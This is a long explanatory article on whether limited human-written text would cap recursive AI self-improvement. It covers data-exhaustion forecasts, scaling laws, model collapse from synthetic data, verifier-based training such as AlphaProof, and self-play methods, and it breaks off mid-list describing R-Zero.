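# Would a shortage of training data cap recursive AI self-improvement?

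## How much human text there is, and when training would use it up

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. AI systems already do a growing share of this work. Some people expect progress to accelerate sharply even if the world's stock of computer chips stays roughly the same, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion. Others expect the process to stall because language models learn from human writing, which is in limited supply.

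The second view starts from how developers build a model. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about 0.8 of an English word. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Pre-training is the stage that consumes human text. An automated researcher can devise a better training method, write the code and run the experiment, but it cannot add to what people have written. If each better model needs more human text than the last, the supply of that text would limit progress however many automated researchers there were.

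A shortage of training data could stop recursive self-improvement, slow it, or limit it to fields where data remain plentiful. Which of these to expect depends partly on how much text exists and how much a model would improve with more.

### What more text buys

Researchers have found that a model's performance improves with size and data along a smooth curve, which they can estimate from many small training runs and extend to large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues published the most widely used version, the Chinchilla scaling law, in 2022:

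L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. E is the unpredictability of language, which no amount of training removes. A/N^a is the loss added by using a model that is too small, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on too little text.

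If D stays fixed while N grows, the middle term shrinks towards zero and the other two stay the same, so the loss approaches E + B/D^b but never goes below it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fits the constants to small models. With those constants, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.35 + 0.67 + 0.74, or 2.76. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would reach 2.09, and doubling the text would lower that limit to 1.90.

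The Chinchilla law's simple sum is not quite right when text is scarce, because it makes the penalty for a shortage the same for large and small models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that a shortage hurts large models more. They proposed a formula that links the terms for model size and amount of text, and it fits much better. Under this formula, loss still has a floor that depends on the amount of text, so the argument holds. But the values of B and b depend on the training method and the kind of text, so a better method can change them.

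The law is stated in tokens, so it is a guide to shortages of quantity, meaning too little data of a known kind. Two other shortages matter at least as much for the argument about self-improvement. There is a shortage of quality when data is abundant but shows too low a level of skill, as a million beginners' attempts at a proof would. There is a shortage of coverage when no data exists on some skill, perhaps because the people who have it never write down what they do. The best-known forecasts are mainly about quantity.

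### The forecasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published the first of these projections. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training sets with the growth of the data supply. They concluded that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, with median dates in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They called their own assumptions unrealistic, since the projection assumed that past trends would continue and that nobody would find a major way to learn more from less data. After polling members of the Epoch team, they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040 at only about 20%.

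Two years later, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date in *Will we run out of data?*, giving a median of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for full use of the stock. Two findings from 2023 account for most of the change. The 2022 forecast had assumed that good text was about half ordinary web pages and half books, papers and other curated material, for a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues then showed that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a model can train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five. Together, these changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, not far from Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion.

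The 2024 estimate is simple enough to redo by hand. For the supply, Villalobos and colleagues took the size of Google's index as a stand-in for the searchable web:

| Step | Figure | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 250 billion | |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 1,750 trillion bytes |
| Bytes per token | 4 | about 440 trillion tokens |
| Share worth training on | 10 to 40% | 44 to 175 trillion tokens |
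| Gain from repetition | up to 5 times | at most 220 to 875 trillion tokens |

The published figure for the raw stock is 510 trillion rather than 440 trillion, because it comes from a simulation using whole ranges instead of multiplying single values. The effective stock is the amount of public human text usable for training after removing poor text and counting useful repetition. Keeping a fifth of the raw stock and tripling that for repetition gives about 306 trillion, and the published range is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

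The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and their size had been growing 2.4 times a year. Four more years at that rate would multiply their size by 33, to about 330 trillion tokens in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues checked this against a projection of computing power. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and under the Chinchilla law the best ratio is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so D = √(20C/6), where C is the number of operations. A run of 5 × 10^28 operations, which they expected in 2028, would need about 400 trillion tokens.

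With growth this fast, the date depends surprisingly little on the size of the stock. A tenfold error in the supply moves the crossing by only 2.6 years. For the same reason, private data would help little. By their estimate, adding social media platforms and messaging apps could bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens, which would delay the crossing by about a year and a half, ignoring legal and privacy obstacles. Overtraining matters more. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla law, because small models are cheaper to run. If developers overtrained by a factor of 5, the stock would last until 2027, and by a factor of 100, only until 2025.

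Villalobos and colleagues still did not predict that progress would halt. They calculated that even with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, making models larger would deliver gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levelled off at the floor given by the scaling law. They also expected developers to get around that floor by using text written by models, other kinds of data, or methods that learn more from each token. They expected this partly because AI companies had spent far less on data than on computing, and a shortage would reverse that. They dismissed the idea of paying people to write, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

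### "Peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, raised this worry at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He argued that computing power keeps increasing but "the data is not growing because we have but one internet", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He compared data to a fossil fuel and said the field had reached peak data.

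Sutskever predicted the end of "pre-training as we know it", which is a narrower claim than that AI progress would stop. He said that existing data can still take AI further, according to a news report of the talk reposted by Low (2024). McKay, in *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, reports that Sutskever expected systems that reason and act as agents to come next.

Developers had not used up the text either. The training set for Meta's Llama 3, among the largest disclosed by then, held 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of Epoch's estimate of the effective stock. But Sutskever was right about the difference in growth rates. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the searchable web was growing by between 0% and 10% a year, and training sets by 140%.

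Sutskever returned to the subject in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his view that the field went through an age of research until 2020 and an age of scaling until 2025, and is now in another age of research. He thought that making models a hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. The Decoder adds that he saw scaling continue in reinforcement learning, and that he wants models to learn as efficiently as people do. These are judgements rather than measurements, and they come from an experienced practitioner who also runs a company built on the bet that new ideas now matter more than size.

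### What developers disclosed in 2026

If training sets had kept growing 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026. The disclosed figures are well below that. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* report gives 30 trillion for the main pre-training run. Both companies count all tokens processed, including repeats, whereas the forecast was for distinct text, so the true gap may be wider.

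Growth from 10 trillion to 33 trillion tokens in two years is a factor of 1.8 a year. At that pace, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2030, later than the median forecast but still inside the interval. But a handful of disclosures cannot settle the matter, because the leading closed laboratories do not publish the sizes of their training sets. Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their data for that reason, and used estimates of computing power to guess that each was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. DeepSeek judged V4-Pro to be three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests, so the size of its training set is probably some guide to theirs, but nobody outside those companies can check.

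The breakdown of training data in Microsoft AI's report shows that the company ran short of high-quality text well before it ran short of text overall. It used no text written by language models in pre-training and tried to filter such text out of what it collected, which left 29.2 trillion distinct tokens. The run used only about half of the 8.1 trillion tokens of general web text, and a sixteenth of an equally large store of text in languages other than English. Meanwhile, it trained on the 0.3 trillion tokens of good mathematics more than five times on average, under a rule that no dataset should repeat more than eight times.

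The same figures give reason to doubt the supply estimate. Epoch's arithmetic implies at least 44 trillion distinct tokens worth training on. Microsoft AI found 29.2 trillion, a quarter of them computer code, in its own web crawl, the public archive Common Crawl, and licensed books and journals. Its collection doesn't cover the whole web, and it left out sites whose owners had opted out. But many owners are opting out. Benzinga's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Rings Alarm Bells* cites a Data Provenance Initiative study which found that website owners closed off 25% of high-quality sources to AI companies between 2023 and 2024. A developer can lawfully gather only part of the text that exists.

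### Getting more out of the same text

How much a shortage hurts also depends on how much a model can learn from text it has already seen. The standard early answer came from Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023. They proposed that each further pass over a text is worth less than the one before:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Training repeatedly on the same text is worth at most as much as training once on U × (1 + R*) tokens of fresh text, where U is the number of distinct tokens and R* is a constant fitted to experiments. If R* is 4, the limit is five times the number of distinct tokens, which is the ceiling Epoch used. A second pass is then worth 88% as much as fresh text, and a twentieth about 1%. In practice, researchers adopted the rule that about four passes over the same text work nearly as well as fresh text.

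Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how a developer should train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They used only 200 million tokens. The usual recipe, with more passes and larger models, eventually made the loss rise, because the models were memorising the text instead of learning from it. Two old techniques helped a great deal. One was weight decay, which discourages memorising by keeping a model's parameters small during training; the best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The other was to train several models separately and average their predictions. They estimated, by extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match these techniques. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each achieved a factor of 3.75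 without extrapolation.

Kim and colleagues also report a larger saving in data, 17.5-fold, in further training on mathematics, where eight averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens beat one trained on 73 billion. This figure deserves some caution because the model with more text used the settings of an earlier paper. Better settings alone, on the same 4 billion tokens, closed about half of the gap in average score between the two. So part of the saving comes from tuning the training run, which could presumably have helped the model with more text too.

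The scaling laws of 2026 are less encouraging about plain repetition. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to 1 billion parameters and found that the 2023 formula cannot represent a loss that rises with repetition. They added a penalty that, in its simplest form, is proportional to the number of extra passes times the size of the model, divided by the amount of distinct text. Past a certain point, a developer does better to build a larger model than to keep repeating the text. In a test with 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing, the Chinchilla law favoured a model of 700 million parameters and ten passes. Their law favoured 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the resulting model predicted new text clearly better. Strong weight decay cut the penalty by about 70%.

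Qin and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They measured how much a repeated token is worth compared with a fresh one, in models of up to 600 million parameters, and found that its value falls as models grow. Their fitted formula implies that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If the formula is extended to 100 billion parameters at the same ratio, endless repetition would add the equivalent of only half the original text. That size is far outside the range they tested, so the number could easily be wrong. But if repeated tokens do lose value as models grow, the 2024 forecast allowed too much for repetition. Removing that allowance entirely would cut Epoch's 300 trillion tokens to roughly 100 trillion.

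Other techniques have the opposite effect and let a model learn more from the same text, though the gains are smaller. Xu and colleagues supplemented ordinary training by hiding random words in the text and having the model predict the next word. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, and their largest training set had 400 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek used.

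All of these experiments are small, and it is not yet known whether the savings hold at full scale. If the fivefold saving does hold, it would postpone the shortage by a little under two years with training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, or by nearly three years at the slower rate in the 2026 disclosures. Researchers, human or automated, would have to keep finding savings of that size every few years to postpone the shortage indefinitely.

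## Experiments and theorems on training models on model-written text

A developer who runs short of human text can train on synthetic data, meaning data produced by a model. Synthetic data is cheap and has no obvious upper limit, so if it worked as well as human text, the forecasts of a shortage would hardly matter. The usual objection is model collapse, in which successive models trained on their predecessors' output lose rare content first and general quality later. If collapse were unavoidable, an automated researcher could not overcome a shortage by generating its own training data.

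### Collapse when each model learns from the last

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, ran the best-known experiment. They took OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued this way for nine generations.

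The researchers measured quality by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that the uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 34 equally likely ones. Training on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. In later generations, training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each generation also saw a random 10% of the original data, and the loss of quality was minor. That version used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data. Without any original data, the generated text became much worse. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

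The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unlikely phrasing. Rare content would probably disappear more slowly under ordinary random sampling than it did in this experiment.

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three errors that build up over the generations:

- Statistical error arises because a finite sample misses some of what the model could have produced. They consider this the main cause.
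- Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks.
- Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best model even with unlimited data.

In early collapse, the model loses the rare content in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original distribution and usually varies far less.

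A small example shows the statistical error. Suppose a fact appears in 1% of texts, and each model learns only from 100 texts written by the previous model. The chance that none of the 100 texts contains the fact is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A model that has never seen the fact will not write about it, so no later model will learn it.

The same thing happens to the spread of a normal distribution. If we draw 100 samples from one and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable, the fitted variance is on average 99% of the true variance. It is too small because it is measured from the samples' own mean, and the samples lie slightly closer to that than to the true mean. If we then draw 100 new samples from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat, the expected variance falls by 1% each round and is about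 37% of the original after 100 rounds. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs that keep much more of their variance pull up the average.

Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero even when each generation uses unbiased estimates. The expected variance then stays constant, but each generation multiplies the actual variance by a random factor, and equal percentage falls and rises shrink it overall. For example, a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99% of the original variance.

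Larger samples reduce the expected loss of variance, to only 1% after 100 rounds if each round uses 10,000 samples instead of 100. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) models repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters and studies how quickly the number of samples per round must grow to prevent collapse. If that number stays fixed, the losses accumulate. If the estimates are biased, it must grow faster than if they are unbiased.

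### Keeping the old data

All of this assumes that each generation's output replaces most or all of the earlier data. But on the web, old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing data with accumulating it.

Their theorem concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. The first model learns from real data. Each later model learns from data labelled by earlier models, with fresh noise added. If k is the error of the first model, the expected error after n rounds is:

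data replaced: k × n

data accumulated: k × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds k × π²/6

Since π²/6 is about 1.64, accumulation never adds more than 64% to the first model's error, however many rounds are run. Replacement multiplies the error by 100 after 100 rounds. Accumulation does better because it dilutes the noise from each round. Data from round i make up only 1/i of the dataset when they are added, so their noise moves the fitted weights by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

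Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and a low value makes the model choose its most likely words more often.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, data accumulated | Round 4, data replaced |
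|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, at low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The accumulating models even improved slightly, probably because each one trained on more text than the last. To separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its origin, the researchers also replaced the data with entirely synthetic sets that grew as fast as the accumulated data. The small GPT-2 model reached 2.18 in round four, which is better than 2.39 but still worse than where it started, so both the amount of text and the original text mattered. The low-temperature row supports the suspicion about beam search, since models that wrote only likely text collapsed much faster.

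This result has limitations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories dataset, so the "real" data were already synthetic and unusually uniform. In a test on photographs of faces, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces gradually lost details such as glasses. The theorem also assumes that the training set grows forever, which a developer with a limited computing budget cannot sustain. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of using the data, including one in which data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. In that setting, the models degraded gradually, without an explosion of error.

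### Strong model collapse

A developer who wants the next model to be better needs more than a bound on the error. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) concluded that larger datasets may stop helping when a fixed share of the data is synthetic, even if that share is as small as one part in a thousand.

The main result is again about linear regression. Real data follow one set of weights and synthetic data follow a slightly different set. If a share p of the data is synthetic, a model fitted to unlimited data ends up a fraction p of the way from the real data's weights to the synthetic data's. More data of the same mixture therefore cannot lower its error below about p² × m, where m is the error of a model that learned only the synthetic data's weights.

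The formula also shows how small the floor can be. At a synthetic share of 0.1%, p² is one millionth, and at 10% it is one hundredth. "Collapse" here means that improvement eventually stops, perhaps at a very good level, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that grows without limit, so both theorems can be true.

The floor matters in practice only if the synthetic share of the data and the mismatch between synthetic and real data both stay fixed as the dataset grows. In the setting of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, more data in each round also makes the model that writes the synthetic data more accurate, so the mismatch shrinks. Dohmatob and colleagues also count as synthetic any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so their theorem is at least as much about mixing sources as about machine-written text. By their definition, forum posts by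 real people are synthetic for a model tested on encyclopaedia articles, and every large training set already contains a lot of synthetic data.

Dohmatob and colleagues extended the analysis to a simplified kind of neural network and found that larger models generally suffer more from poor synthetic data, though this tendency can reverse once the model's size exceeds the number of training examples. Experiments on GPT-2 models trained on children's stories supported the theory. Giving synthetic data less weight does not remove the floor. More elaborate schemes that repeatedly mix in real data can reduce the problem, but they need the supply of real data to grow at least as fast as the synthetic data, which a developer facing a shortage cannot provide.

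### Rephrased text in pre-training

Developers who use synthetic text in pre-training tend to have a model rewrite human documents, so that the facts still come from people. They rarely ask it to write freely.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared raw web pages with three kinds of synthetic text: pages rewritten in clear, encyclopaedic English, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new "textbooks" that a model generated from keywords. At large data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. The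 best share of encyclopaedic rewrites in the mixture was about 30% at every scale they tested. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in the smaller runs.

Kang and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to estimate the loss that each mixture would approach with unlimited data and model size. Every mixture of synthetic and web text had a lower estimated limit than web text alone, the opposite of what strong model collapse would suggest. The comparison somewhat favors synthetic data because the web pages were unfiltered, and part of the gain probably comes from cleaning them up. It also covers only one round of training.

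Rephrasing poor text could ease the shortage of high-quality text that Microsoft AI ran into. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can turn poor web text into useful training data. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on good web text from one collection gave a score of 11.8, and training on poor web text gave 8.8. Replacing half of the good text with poor text rewritten as tutorials raised the score to 13.0.

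The format made more difference than the model that did the rewriting. Training on pages rewritten as maths problems, tables, lists of questions or tutorials gave better results than training on the best ordinary web collection, which scored 13.8. A rewriting model with 1 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion. Kang and colleagues had similarly found no gain from a 70-billion-parameter model over one with 8 billion. Varied output mattered more than following the instructions exactly. One model followed them perfectly but began 7,619 of 10,000 maths problems in the same way, and training on its output worked less well than training on the more varied output of a less careful model. Using the best small model, Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens with the equivalent of about 600 days on one graphics processor.

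Niklaus and colleagues found the best synthetic share to be 60 to 80%, about double the figure from Kang and colleagues, most likely because the two teams measured different things. Kang and colleagues scored models on how well they predict human text, which favours training on human text. Niklaus and colleagues used question-and-answer benchmarks, which favour training on text in that format, as they acknowledge. Models trained on their synthetic mixtures did much better on reading comprehension and slightly worse on everyday common sense.

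In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, of whether synthetic text helps a model predict the kind of human text that is scarce. They trained a model of 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text and up to 32 rewritten versions of each document. With all 32 versions, the loss on fresh web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text, and then levelled off. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised the factor to 1.64, and stretching each document with written explanations of how one part leads to the next raised it to 1.80. If the factor of 1.80 held at full scale, it would postpone a shortage by about eight months with training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, or by a year at the slower pace that developers disclosed in 2026.

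In all three studies, an existing model did the rewriting. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which had been trained on far more text than the 200 million tokens they allowed their own model. Some of the gain may therefore come from what Llama learned from that extra text, and a frontier developer could not count on having a rewriting model trained on more text than its own. Kim and colleagues argue that the method should also work when a model rewrites its own training data, but they did not test this from scratch because it would have cost too much.

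### Models that train on code they have approved

An automated research system would have to generate data and train on it many times, and it might also have to judge that data itself. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested this in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* with four code-writing models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a review policy picked 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model further on those.

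The experiments compared three kinds of policy for choosing what to train on. One accepted everything. Another used fixed outside checks of whether the program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. Under the third, the model rated its own work and kept the top quarter. This third policy is closed-loop training, in which a model both produces the answers and judges them.

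Every model got worse under every policy. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, initially solved 37% of the problems in HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks. After five rounds it solved 4% with no review, 10% with the compile check and 12% with the better kind of self-review. Code Llama declined least, falling from 29% to 17% with the compile check.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable self-training needs outside verification. They prove that if a model gives the same rating to everything it is likely to write, its review filters out nothing, and they saw signs of this when ratings rose while correctness fell. But their scores support the conclusion only weakly. Self-review beat the outside checks for three of the four models on HumanEval+. The outside checks were also very lenient. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check raised the share of accepted programs that run from 33% to 90%, but a program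 can run and still do the wrong thing, and none of the policies tested whether the programs solved the task.

### Synthetic text in practice

Developers disagree about whether to use synthetic text in pre-training. Arcee AI, an American developer, mixed it into the data for its Trinity Large model, while Microsoft AI kept it out of MAI-Thinking-1 as far as it could. Niklaus and colleagues list several recent models whose developers used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens, and report that the makers of the Nemotron-CC dataset rephrased two trillion tokens. Developers have used synthetic text widely without obvious serious damage to their models, which is some evidence against the more pessimistic interpretations of model collapse, though they choose and filter this text carefully.

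They have less control over what they collect from the web. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on English-language pages from the Common Crawl archive. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, over a third did. The second figure is less certain because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that these are not a random selection.

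The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so its false positive rate is probably about 1%. By 2026 it flagged about 9% of .com pages but only 1% of pages on .edu and .gov sites. A developer can therefore still find mostly human text by choosing sites carefully or using older archives. However, those archives do not grow, and a rising share of new pages is AI-written.

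### Imitation and skill

Most of these studies score a model by how well it matches a fixed body of human text, so a perfect copy would get the best possible score. A model's own unfiltered output contains no information about human writing that the model has not already learned. Training on that output therefore cannot improve the model's score, and it is unsurprising that repeated rounds make it worse.

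Self-improvement requires gains in skill, not a closer match to ordinary human text. A model that wrote better proofs than almost anyone would get no credit for them on a test of predicting ordinary text, and might score lower. A model that stopped making beginners' mistakes would be a better research assistant, but these experiments would count the change as damage because the model had lost part of the human distribution. Song and colleagues did measure skill, and it fell, but their training loop gave the model no information about which programs were correct.

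## Self-play and reinforcement learning: data made by trying and checking

A training loop can supply that information if it includes a verifier, meaning anything that can check an answer independently of the model that gave it. The rules of a game, a software test and a proof checker are all verifiers. With a verifier, a developer can turn a model's attempts into data better than the model's average output.

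### What a check adds

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 20% of its attempts. A developer has it make 100 attempts, checks each one with a verifier, discards the 80 or so that fail and trains the model on the rest. The model wrote all of this data, but every answer in it is correct, so training on it should raise the success rate. The new information comes from the verifier's verdict on each attempt. Reinforcement learning works on the same principle. Some attempts have to succeed, though, because otherwise there are no correct answers to learn from.

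*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) measured how much can be gained by checking a model's output. A small neural network was trained on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, a standard algebra problem with exact answers. The network's first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it listed 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right in 60.4% of cases. But the candidate the network rated most probable was right in only 19.2%, so it often produced the right answer but couldn't pick it out.

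The researchers then trained new networks on the first one's answers. A network trained on unchecked answers was worse than the first, even with 10 million answers, 50 times the original data. Training only on answers that had passed a perfect check nearly doubled the accuracy.

A verifier does not have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues proved that, for a simple task with two possible answers and unlimited data, training succeeds if the share of wrong answers in the model's output is below

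φ / (φ + ψ)

where φ is the share of right answers that the check keeps and ψ is the share of wrong answers that it keeps. Above that limit, the new model learns the opposite of the truth. The condition simply means that right answers must outnumber wrong ones in the data that remain. If 80% of the answers are wrong and the check keeps every right one, it must stop more than three-quarters of the wrong ones. The eigenvalue task was more forgiving, and a check that stopped about half of the wrong answers was enough to beat the original network. This is probably because there are many ways to get an eigenvalue wrong, so the errors do not all push the new network in the same direction.

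### When the model checks itself

If a model could check its own answers well enough, a developer would not need an outside verifier. How far self-checking can go depends on the generation-verification gap, which *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines as the accuracy of the answers a model approves minus the accuracy of all its answers. If the gap is positive, the model can tell good answers from bad ones to some extent, and training on the approved answers can improve it.

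The gap depends heavily on the task. On factual questions, it was below one percentage point even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% of them correctly. A model that does not know a fact usually cannot check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, most models showed no useful gap, but the same 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of the solutions it approved were correct.

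When Song, Zhang and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed in models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Once a model has learned what it can from its own judgements, further rounds do not improve it.

### AlphaZero and AlphaProof

Training without human examples is older than today's language models. *LongZero* (2026) traces it to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that played Go. Its successor, AlphaZero, used self-play, in which a model generates its own opponents or problems and learns from the results. The rules of chess determine who has won, so every game AlphaZero played against itself gave it reliable new data at almost no cost. It mastered chess in four hours of training, according to Transformer's news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

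*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built by applying the same method to mathematics. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes possible next steps and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program then tries the promising steps in Lean. AlphaProof loses one point for each step, which rewards short proofs, and the network learns only from attempts that end in a verified proof or disproof.

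A chess program can start every game from the same position, but a theorem prover needs a large supply of different problems. Hubert and colleagues began with about 1 million problems in ordinary language and trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate them into Lean. Experts translated the first 2,500 by hand as training examples. The model produced about 80 million formal problems, including several versions of each original. Translation errors did little harm, because a bad translation was usually still a precise statement that their prover, AlphaProof, could try to prove or disprove. Making these problems took about 100,000 days of computing on one of Google's AI chips, more than the 80,000 days AlphaProof spent learning to solve them.

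At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants get. Because a model cannot learn from a problem it always fails, AlphaProof used that time to generate easier or related versions of the problem and train on them.

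AlphaProof relied on human data. Before reinforcement learning, it trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of proofs written by people. Those proof steps also made up 10% of its training data during reinforcement learning, and the other 90% came from proofs and disproofs it found itself. At that stage it needed human problems but no new human proofs. The supply of good problems may still have limited it. The translator was right on the first attempt for 81% of a sample of Olympiad algebra problems but only 33% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. AlphaProof's best scores on past Olympiad problems were 73% in algebra and 20% in combinatorics. The weaker results in combinatorics could also mean that it is simply hard to express in Lean.

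A model with an exact verifier can also go beyond anything in its training text. Hubert and colleagues note that relatives of AlphaZero have found faster methods of sorting data and multiplying matrices. These methods were new, so people could not have supplied them as examples.

### Language models that set their own problems

Several groups have tried to remove the human problems too. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model sets itself programming tasks and learns from solving them, and a program that runs the code checks the results. A related method, R-Zero, has no outside check at all. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe how it works. Two copies of the same model take turns training:

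1. The first copy, the challenger, writes a mathematics question.
2. The second copy, the solver, answers it many times.
3. The training program takes the most common answer as correct. If six out of ten attempts give 12, then 12 becomes the label.
4. The challenger earns most when about half of the solver's answers agree, a sign that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. It loses points for questions worded like others in the same batch.
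5. The solver then trains on new questions of middling difficulty and earns a reward when its answer matches the label.

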